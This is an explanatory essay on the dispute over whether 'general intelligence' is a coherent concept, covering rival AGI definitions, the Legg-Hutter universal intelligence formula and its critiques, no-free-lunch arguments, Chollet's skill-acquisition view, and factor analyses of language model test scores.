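# How disagreement over whether "general intelligence" is a coherent target shapes AI safety priorities

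## What "general intelligence" means and the three questions in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though no definition is generally accepted. Several leading AI companies have made AGI their stated goal, and much of the writing on AI safety treats its arrival as the event to prepare for. Other researchers think the term doesn't refer to anything definite. Some doubt that intelligence is one thing that a machine could have "in general", and others doubt that reaching any particular level of it would make a difference. People who disagree about this often also disagree about which dangers AI poses, how soon they will come, and what companies and governments should do about them. It is harder to establish whether the disagreement about general intelligence explains the others.

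When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to judge for themselves (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed a few days later. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the claim because she knew of no definition stable enough to judge it against. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes her alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". A year earlier, in *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender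 (2025) had called it a vague signifier that helps technology executives avoid accountability.

### From a research banner to a company goal

Researchers aimed for general machine intelligence before the term "AGI" existed. Alan Turing wrote in 1947 of machines with general capabilities, and the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop hoped to simulate human intelligence as a whole. For decades afterwards, researchers mostly built narrow systems, each good at one task. The chess program Deep Blue, for example, beat the world champion in the 1990s but could do nothing else. By the 1990s the field was in one of its periodic slumps, and anyone who talked about real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase", as AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's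 *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that researchers took up the term "AGI" to get back to the original goal.

Goertzel and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, popularised the term AGI from 2002, according to jasmi.news' essay *agi (disambiguation)*. Goertzel's early definition required some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied settings, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system at its creation. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the name as a pejorative because it divided researchers into those pursuing the real goal and those supposedly wasting their time on games. She adds that some of the work on games later helped advance machine intelligence.

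The pioneers saw no reason to think humans were the peak of what is possible, so they expected AGI to lead in time to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. On this older conception, the human level had no special importance, and Goertzel told Musser it was "an arbitrary point."

The term then came to require less. Earlier tests had included physical tasks. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon grease a car and tell a joke, and the "coffee test" asks a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots remained bad at such tasks, and common definitions narrowed, Mitchell says, first to cognitive tasks and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Definitions also dropped self-understanding. Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula, for instance, scores an agent only by how well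 it achieves goals across many environments.

Meanwhile, OpenAI put AGI in its founding mission, raised billions of dollars on the promise of it, and wrote it into its partnership with Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). Under that partnership, Microsoft's access to later technology would shrink if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. A trigger is a condition like this one, which brings duties or rights into force under a contract, a company policy or a law. By September 2026 the contract no longer depended on the term, and Brockman was describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

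### Four kinds of definition

Current definitions of AGI differ mainly in what they measure, and economic definitions measure work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This resembles an older proposal by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, the "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Somebody could in principle check whether a system meets such a standard. But economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, as Johnson told Information Age, so a change in the labour market could make a system qualify as AGI without any change in the system itself. Jasmi.news describes a blunter version, reportedly contained in the Microsoft agreement, that defines AGI as systems that can reach $100 billion in profits.

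A cognitive definition counts mental abilities regardless of their economic value. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the directors of the institute, an essay platform launched in September 2026, define AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain". This standard is strict because a single lasting gap disqualifies a system. Legg, one of the directors, could therefore call it premature to declare AGI in the same month that Brockman and Huang were declaring it. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales applied much the same standard when he confidently predicted that testers would find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. OpenAI also has a looser wording, systems "generally smarter than humans", which Constantin (2026) gives in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI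 has arrived*. Johnson objects that this wording does not specify which humans, smarter at what, or with which tools.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to replace the single threshold for AGI with a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other grades performance as no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso or superhuman. The paper rated ChatGPT and similar models of the time "emerging AGI", meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The next grade, "competent", corresponded to what most people had meant by AGI. Those ratings are now out of date, and the scheme was incomplete from the start. As Scientific American pointed out, the paper did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to set the human level for comparison.

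The remaining approach defines the technology by its effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation Open Philanthropy funded work on AI risk, preferred "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is meant to include systems that transform the world even though they lack many human abilities. Nobody can confirm a transition of that size until it is well under way, so the term is more useful for naming a concern than for setting a trigger for action.

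According to the AGI Society, the field has no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. The proposals it lists range from Turing's imitation game to a set of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, of which a system should complete at least eight. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses several families of definition to evaluate the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim holds under definitions based on task performance, but fails under those that require a high enough place on a scale like DeepMind's, a full profile of human mental abilities, or efficient learning of new skills. Under an economic definition, the claim can't be settled without evidence that machines are replacing labour, and people who consider the term empty decline to judge it.

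One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts carry little weight, and some may already be out of date because the evidence is from 2024 and 2025. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI competition solved 24 percent of the puzzles, which test how efficiently a system learns something new. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9 percent on a later version, ARC-AGI-3, in one of two test set-ups, and 62.7 percent in the other. The foundation that runs the test, which is built around one definition of general intelligence, still declined to call Astra AGI. Aguilera Briones argues that research into how AI systems behave and what risks they pose can go on without the label, but that announcements of AGI's arrival, and any law or contract that takes "AGI" as its trigger, depend on it.

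### The claim that AGI came with early language models

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here. Explaining the reasoning again to Musser, Agüera y Arcas began by separating generality from level of ability. The first large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Predicting text well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and a model that has learned both can attempt tasks for which nobody trained it. On this view, language is an "AGI-complete" task, because there is no fixed limit to what one can ask of a system that has mastered it. The model can use other software for tasks it does poorly.

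One objection is that talking and reasoning are separate in people. Patients who lose speech through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation, so the human case is a poor guide. Other objectors apply different standards. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than today's models and would learn better from much less text. Goertzel, after using Astra, found it fast and useful but without a creative spark.

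These people largely agree about what the models can do, but disagree about whether generality depends on how many tasks a system can take on or on how it learns and creates. If breadth is enough, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have a good case, and the DeepMind scale partly supports it by placing the chatbots of 2023 on the general side of the grid. If they are right that generality arrived several years ago, its arrival was not in itself the moment of danger, and anyone who expects such a moment must tie it to a higher level or to something other than generality.

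### Three questions in one word

"Is AGI near, and is it dangerous?" packs together three questions which need separate answers.

One question is whether general intelligence is a single property. Intelligence realism is the view that intelligence is a single capacity on which different systems can be compared, while intelligence pluralism is the view that it is many capacities, each bound to its context, with no common measure. The best-known evidence for realism is that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that such tests capture the values and conditions of a particular culture. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, denies that there is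 any general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because abilities trade off against one another. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but the same rapid change makes them poor long-term planners. Mitchell said on Science Friday that human intelligence suits the environments people live in and does not extend to everything. Pluralists can also point to the jaggedness of AI, which is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. For example, AI systems discovered new proteins before they could count the letters in "strawberry".

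Another question is whether general capability has a threshold at which the risks or impacts of AI change sharply, or whether capability and its effects grow by degrees, with no single level mattering most. Threshold arguments most often invoke an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and progress accelerates. The jasmi.news essay takes the continuous view. It contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which a country either has or lacks, and compares talk of AGI with talk of climate tipping points, where people ask whether the fatal line is near while fires and species loss mount unevenly around them. Some AI developers have moved towards this view. Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had at first expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out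 like that at all". Altman has suggested that AGI may already have passed unnoticed, as Windows Central reported. These remarks count against the idea that AGI's arrival would be obvious, but they leave open whether the risks change sharply at some later level of capability, or at one that nobody noticed.

The question of speed is separate and has two parts, progress in the laboratory and diffusion, which is the adoption of a technology across an economy. Laboratory progress is often measured by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. Diffusion can take decades, as it did for electricity. A forecast that AI will soon be able to do the tasks in most jobs is therefore different from a forecast that it will soon do most jobs, although both are called AGI timelines.

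An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A single property, such as temperature or height, may or may not have a threshold. Water boils at a certain temperature, but nothing comparable happens to a person at a certain height. A threshold does not require a single underlying property either. A system could be mediocre at most things and still become good enough at finding software flaws that an attacker no longer needs skilled help. Companies write rules for that case using capability thresholds, which are stated levels of one specific ability that call for set safeguards. The existence of a threshold also does not determine how fast change happens. A quantity that doubles every few months rises smoothly but very fast, and a sharp threshold can be a century away.

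People hold many of these combinations of views. Goertzel thinks general intelligence is real but the human level is arbitrary. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think generality is real and has already been achieved. The DeepMind Institute's directors think AGI is real but not yet here, and they expect the remaining gaps to be closed soon. However, they worry about losing control of "future self-improving systems", a narrower idea than their definition of AGI. Dropping the term AGI did not make Dario Amodei or Karnofsky less worried. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids it as too "religious" and "sci-fi" and speaks of "powerful AI", yet in September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down its frontier releases. Karnofsky also did without the term but still expected a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

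Doubters' views vary just as much. Gopnik calls AGI a marketing slogan on the ground that intelligence is many things, but that implies nothing about how much harm a collection of separate skills could do. Hanna and Bender object to the term mainly because of what it lets companies get away with. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the spread of AI into use to set the pace of its effects. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a route to catastrophe that doesn't require AI to reach any special level. In her account, many smaller disruptions weaken society to a breaking point, where some event brings on a collapse from which it cannot recover.

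Because the questions are separate, different evidence bears on each. Theoretical arguments about whether one scale can rank every possible agent bear only on whether general intelligence is one property. Scores across many tests bear mostly on that same question, since a strong general factor among AI systems would favour realism and lastingly uneven scores would favour pluralism. Trends in scores and time horizons bear on speed, and less directly on thresholds, because danger could jump while ability rises smoothly, for example when a model becomes able to finish an attack without a person's help. Examining written risk arguments can show which conclusions need a threshold as a premise. Surveys and forecasts can show whether people who believe in AGI as a milestone also expect it sooner or fear it more, but they provide little evidence of why.

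Company policies and laws provide more practical evidence, because their drafters must choose a trigger that someone can check. The trigger can be a declaration of AGI, a capability threshold, or a compute threshold, which is a set number of calculations (counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model.

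## Theoretical arguments over whether intelligence is one property

If general intelligence is a single property, it should be possible to place a person, an octopus and a language model on the same scale. Some theorists have tried to construct such a scale, and others have argued that none is possible. Much of the argument is mathematical and older than today's AI systems.

### A single score for every agent

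*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) makes the strongest formal case for a single scale of intelligence. It summarizes what psychologists' definitions have in common as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then defines each part of that phrase mathematically.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the best guess is one head, but an intelligent player who keeps seeing two will suspect a bias and change the guess. Almost any game, exam or job fits this pattern, because an environment can attach rewards to any outcome. An agent's universal intelligence is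 its weighted total over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
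- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and any equal weights above zero would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. Intelligence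 tests count 10 as the right answer, so a measure of intelligence should give a high average score to an agent that looks for simple patterns, even if the agent is sometimes wrong. Giving simple environments more weight raises that agent's score.

For simple cases the formula gives the order one would expect. The chess computer Deep Blue ranks low because it does very well at chess, a single environment with a small weight, but fails in nearly every other environment. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward ranks higher. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, treats simpler ones as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank. They suggested that humans might score no higher than some learning algorithms,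 because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the senses.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the formula defines intelligence but can't serve directly as a test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to turn it into a test that researchers could run. This limit is not a strong objection to the definition, because mathematicians have a precise definition of randomness even though nobody can test a sequence for every possible pattern.

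### How the weights decide the ranking

A more serious objection is that anyone who adds up agents' results from different environments must first choose how much each environment counts, and that choice can reverse the ranking of the agents.

| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Total with weights 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
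| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Agent A is well ahead of agent B when the first environment carries most of the weight, but B is ahead when all three environments are weighted equally. The order flips when the first environment carries 40 percent of the weight. Agent C does at least as well as the others in every environment, so it comes first under any weights that count all three. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two agents only if each does better than the other in some environment.

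In the universal measure, the weights depend on a "reference machine", which is roughly the programming language for the descriptions. Switching to another language lengthens any shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two, but even ten extra bits change a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

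Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives no reward after the first departure from it. They then choose a reference machine that puts most of the weight on this environment. Every other environment keeps some weight, so the measure still counts as universal, yet the agent that does nothing now scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. A similar construction can make an AIXI built for one reference machine score close to zero on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

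A ranking without weights would place one agent above another only when it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The same paper shows that no agent ever beats another in this way across all computable environments. Wherever two agents choose differently, some environment rewards the first choice and punishes the second, and another does the reverse. Agent C beats the others in the table only because the table covers just three environments.

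The formula is still coherent, since each reference machine gives every agent a definite score. But there are many such scales, and a realist needs a reason to prefer one. Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural and would like a criterion for natural ones, but the attempt they discuss failed. One could also require that the machine be easy to translate into some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Other critics object to the basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the formula.

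### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Critics of general intelligence often cite a different result, from *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), which studies algorithms that search for good solutions to a problem. A problem here is a function from a finite set of possible solutions to a finite set of scores. An algorithm tries solutions one at a time, never repeats one, and can use the scores it has seen to choose what to try next. Under the theorem, all algorithms have the same average performance across all possible functions between these two sets, with each function counted equally. This holds after any given number of tries and for any measure of performance that depends only on the scores found.

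For example, if three closed boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, there are eight possible arrangements, all equally likely. When someone opens two boxes and finds a 1 in both, the last box is still equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, because it holds a 0 in one of the two remaining arrangements and a 1 in the other. The same is true whatever the first two boxes contain, so the opened boxes don't help predict the next one, and no strategy for choosing boxes beats any other.

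*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes a stranger consequence of the machine learning version of the theorem. Researchers normally choose between learning methods by checking which one predicts best on held-out data. Always choosing the one that predicts worst would do equally well, averaged over all possible problems. Hardly anyone would choose this way, since few people believe that all possible problems are equally likely.

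Legg and Hutter gave the standard reply to the no-free-lunch theorem when they pointed out that it does not apply to their measure of intelligence, which does not weight environments equally. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for a finite set of equally likely problems. All algorithms have the same average performance if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that any shuffling of a problem's scores among its solutions gives another problem in the set. Real problems are unlikely to meet this condition. On a map of hills, for example, neighbouring points have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would destroy that pattern. The theorem also relies on finite sets. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no similar result holds for functions on the real numbers, apart from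 a few extreme cases.

The reply refutes the claim that no method can be better overall than any other, but it does not identify the better method. Wolpert explains that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it will face, and that pointing out that the real distribution is uneven does not show which algorithm matches it. He adds that attempts to refute the theorem with the theory behind Kolmogorov complexity simply assume a particular distribution. So the problem of the weights remains. The theorem is compatible with the realist view that our world has enough common structure for one way of learning to do well at most things in it, and also with the pluralist view that it does not.

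### Chollet's alternative: efficient learning

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, accepts that no algorithm is good at everything and concludes that a measure of intelligence must specify a range of tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten hours of play and the other after ten thousand. By this definition, the first is more intelligent, although the two are now equally skilled at the game.

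Chollet separates skill from intelligence because developers can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. People need planning, memory and reasoning to play chess, so researchers in the 1970s expected a champion chess program to have those general abilities, but Deep Blue won without them. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

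This puts Chollet at odds with Legg and Hutter over a machine that looks up every answer in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be intelligent, because they care only about how well an agent performs. Chollet compares a program that only records the results of someone else's thinking to the ink and paper of a written proof. People who ask what a system can do will prefer Legg and Hutter's view, while those who ask how it will cope with something new have reason to prefer Chollet's. The difference may hardly matter for familiar dangers, since a skill gained through brute-force training can do as much harm as one gained through insight.

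Chollet compares human intelligence to physical fitness to explain how it can be both general and specialised. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so a statistician would find a general factor of fitness. Yet even a very fit person could not survive on Venus. The mind has similar limits. People easily find a near-shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. They are good at puzzles in two dimensions, worse in three, and effectively helpless in four.

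Chollet therefore calls it "conceptually unsound" to aim for AGI in an absolute sense, and treats generality as a matter of degree within a chosen range of tasks. Choosing the range raises the weighting problem again on a smaller scale, and he accepts that the value of one range over another is subjective. He proposes human tasks as the reference because they are the only range that researchers can currently assess meaningfully. He thinks people may still build systems that learn more efficiently than humans over the same tasks, or that cover a broader range.

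### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that general intelligence does not exist. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied in a public post that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. On their account, the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

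Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors restated his position and replied to this objection in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean being able to adapt to any computable task. They say that humans can do neither. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they don't consider obvious, real people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are unable to do. For instance, Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player in history, but any decent chess program beats him. On this view,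 humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen is good only by human standards.

Neither side's standard helps much in deciding how general people are in practice. Any ordinary programmable computer with enough memory is general in the Turing sense, even if it only ever runs a chess program, so this can't be the generality that chess programs lack. The other standard is far too strict. Most possible functions have no pattern, and every finite system will fail at nearly all of them, so a machine could outdo people at every task anyone cares about and still not count as general.

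Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem against AGI. They add that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. That would follow if every task needed its own share. But learning one task can help with another, as they concede for tasks with a common structure, although they point out that training on some tasks can also make a system worse at others. They are also too quick to dismiss Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible", because a finite system can score well on it without mastering every environment, since the complicated ones hardly count. Their example of AlphaFold, a specialised system that transformed the prediction of protein structures, is better evidence for specialisation. It shows that a specialist won at one task, but the theorem doesn't imply that specialists will always win.

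In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They say this is close to Chollet's definition, except that they refuse to call it general and don't want to use human performance as the yardstick. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. One system may learn languages quickly and engineering slowly, while another does the reverse, so their measure needs weights, just as Legg and Hutter's does.

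The new goal is at least as ambitious as AGI, because a system that could quickly learn to outperform people at anything they do would, after some training, meet many of the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues reject. So although LeCun and Hassabis disagree about whether humans should be called "general" and whether specialised designs will work best, both can expect machines that surpass people across a very wide range of work.

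### Realism and pluralism as theories of intelligence

The philosophical positions behind such disputes are older than AI. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) divides each position into three claims. Realists hold that a single computational process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover it, and that one can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims, holding instead that there are many such processes, that each makes sense only in its own setting, and that rankings across different kinds of system are impossible or meaningless.

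Desert ants are one of the pluralists' main examples. An ant finds its way home across featureless sand by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. In a forest this method would fail, and landmarks would work far better. Pluralists infer that no method of navigation is best everywhere. Realists reply that ants and people are solving the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists object that outside observers impose the description "path planning", and that the ant has no such problem.

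Legg and Hutter's formula already allows different agents to win in different environments and compares them by their totals, so the ant example alone does not refute realism. The pluralist must also claim that no way of calculating the total is better than another. Leike and Hutter's proofs support that claim more directly than examples from biology do. But the proofs concern the set of all computable environments, so a single scale might still be useful for a narrower set, such as the tasks that matter in human societies.

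Realists also appeal to physics, where universal laws hold even though complicated things emerge from them. Pluralists answer that this comparison assumes intelligence has universal building blocks, which is the point in dispute. The two sides also disagree about the octopus, which has much of its nervous system in its arms. Pluralists say this shows that intelligence belongs to a particular body in a particular environment, while realists say it shows only that one process can be spread over several places. In both cases, they agree on the facts but disagree about which level of description matters.

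Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has a drawback. If intelligence is whatever lets a creature succeed in its own niche, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word "loses discriminatory power". They suggest that other properties would then be more useful for analysis, including how dangerous a system is to other agents and how efficient it is in its environment. These are relations between particular agents, so they need no universal scale. This is a reasonable response, but it also means that a pluralist who stops talking about intelligence can still say that one system is more dangerous than another.

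Many people hold a mixture of the two views. Someone may believe that all intelligence has one underlying process but still test each skill separately because no good universal test exists. Chollet is also hard to classify. Oldenburg and colleagues use his puzzles as an example of realist method because the puzzles give one score for general reasoning, but he explicitly rejects a single absolute scale. Oldenburg and colleagues also argue that realists and pluralists tend to have different safety priorities, but that is a claim about researchers and does not follow from either theory.

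Evidence about people can't settle whether intelligence is one property in machines. Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. If she is right, a general factor in human test scores need not carry over to other systems.

### Whether AGI is an essentially contested concept

The philosopher W. B. Gallie observed that competent speakers argue endlessly about the correct use of words such as "art" and "democracy" without any of them being confused. Calling something "art" or a "democracy" both describes and praises it, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the word applies. Gallie called such concepts essentially contested.

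Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence", and with it "general intelligence", fits Gallie's account in several respects. The term expresses approval, it has many components, new cases can change its meaning, and the rival parties know that others use it differently. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the term meets all of Gallie's conditions, in particular that the rivals recognise a common exemplar, an agreed case from which the argument starts. The human mind is the obvious candidate, and many definitions of AGI take it as the model. But LeCun and his co-authors deny that the human mind is general, so for them it can't be the exemplar.

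Some of the disagreement is ambiguity, which is easier to resolve. Legg and Hutter measure reward across environments, while Chollet measures efficiency of learning, so a speaker can say which quantity they mean. Similarly, part of Hassabis's quarrel with LeCun disappears once Hassabis distinguishes "general" from "universal". The remaining disagreement is about which tasks are important enough to count, and a clearer definition can make that judgment explicit but can't settle it.

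Aguilera Briones predicts that further evidence about capabilities will not be enough to end the dispute. That is plausible while systems perform unevenly across tasks, because each party can stress the tasks that favour its own verdict. It would be less plausible for a system like agent C in the table above, which did at least as well as its rivals at every task. If an AI system outdid people at every task that any party considered important, the parties could still disagree about how to weight the tasks, but the system would come out ahead under all of their weightings.

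### Broad competence without a universal scale

If the pluralists are right that no scale can rank all agents, "more intelligent than a human" means nothing until someone specifies the tasks and how much each one counts. Some familiar arguments would also lose the premise that a system moves up a single scale of intelligence as it improves. For example, someone predicting that a system which has overtaken people at mathematics will soon overtake them at persuasion would need separate evidence that the two abilities rise together.

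Even if no system can solve every kind of problem, that would not make broad and dangerous competence impossible. Nobody claims that humans are universal problem-solvers, yet they have acquired a great deal of power over other species. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves argue that AI need not be general to be powerful, since humans are useful without being general. The same reasoning applies to harm. A dangerous system might fail in an artificial environment that punishes its first move, but that failure would not protect people in the real world.

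Proving realism correct would not establish the danger either. Even if theorists agreed on a natural set of weights that gave every agent one correct score, that score could hide a serious weakness or a dangerous strength, as any average can.

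## What test scores show about a general factor in AI systems

Theorists have not agreed on a scale for ranking every possible agent, but researchers can check how existing AI systems rank on existing tests. If language models have a single capacity that could be called intelligence, a model that scores higher than others in mathematics should usually score higher in history and programming too. Several teams have looked for this pattern using methods that psychologists developed for people.

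### How one factor can summarise many tests

Suppose that five models take three tests and get these invented scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 20 | 40 | 75 |
| W | 30 | 50 | 65 |
| X | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Y | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Z | 60 | 70 | 85 |

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The correlation between two tests measures how closely their scores rise and fall together. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation, and negative if high scores on one go with low scores on the other. Each pair of tests in the table has a correlation of 0.7.

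An analyst who wants one number per model first rescales each test so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of spread, is 1. The three tests then have a total variance of 3. Next, the analyst looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of that variance as possible, which statisticians call the first principal component. Here the best weights are equal, and the component captures 2.4 of the 3 units, or 80 percent. Whenever all pairs among K tests have the same positive correlation r, the share is:

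share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Even when tests are unrelated (r = 0), the first principal component explains 33 percent of the variance with three tests and 20 percent with five, so a large share is easier to get with fewer tests.

Factor analysis, a closely related method, treats each score as a hidden factor multiplied by a "loading" (the strength of the link between the test and the factor), plus an error. Some studies report a factor's share of all the variance, while others report its share of only the variance the tests have in common, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

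After rescaling, models V, W and X have the same combined score, although V is the worst of the five at mathematics, W at history and X at programming. So a factor can account for 80 percent of the variation and still not show which subjects each model is bad at. It also doesn't show how the models compare with people. Subtracting 60 points from every history score would make all five models terrible at history without changing the correlations or the factor.

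### From 29 models to thousands

People's scores on different cognitive tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar structure in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tests. The average correlation was 0.56, but three factors, representing comprehension, reasoning and next-word prediction, described the scores better than one. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting words, which suggests that a change can improve one ability and damage another. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as one would expect with so few language models. Comprehension and reasoning also correlated at 0.51, so a general factor could still influence both.

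Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public repository and kept 591 after removing near-copies. Scores on their 12 tests were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and one factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, more than in people. This may be partly because models don't get tired and can answer thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of chance errors on their scores. The tests were also rather similar, and none measured spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the term AGI.

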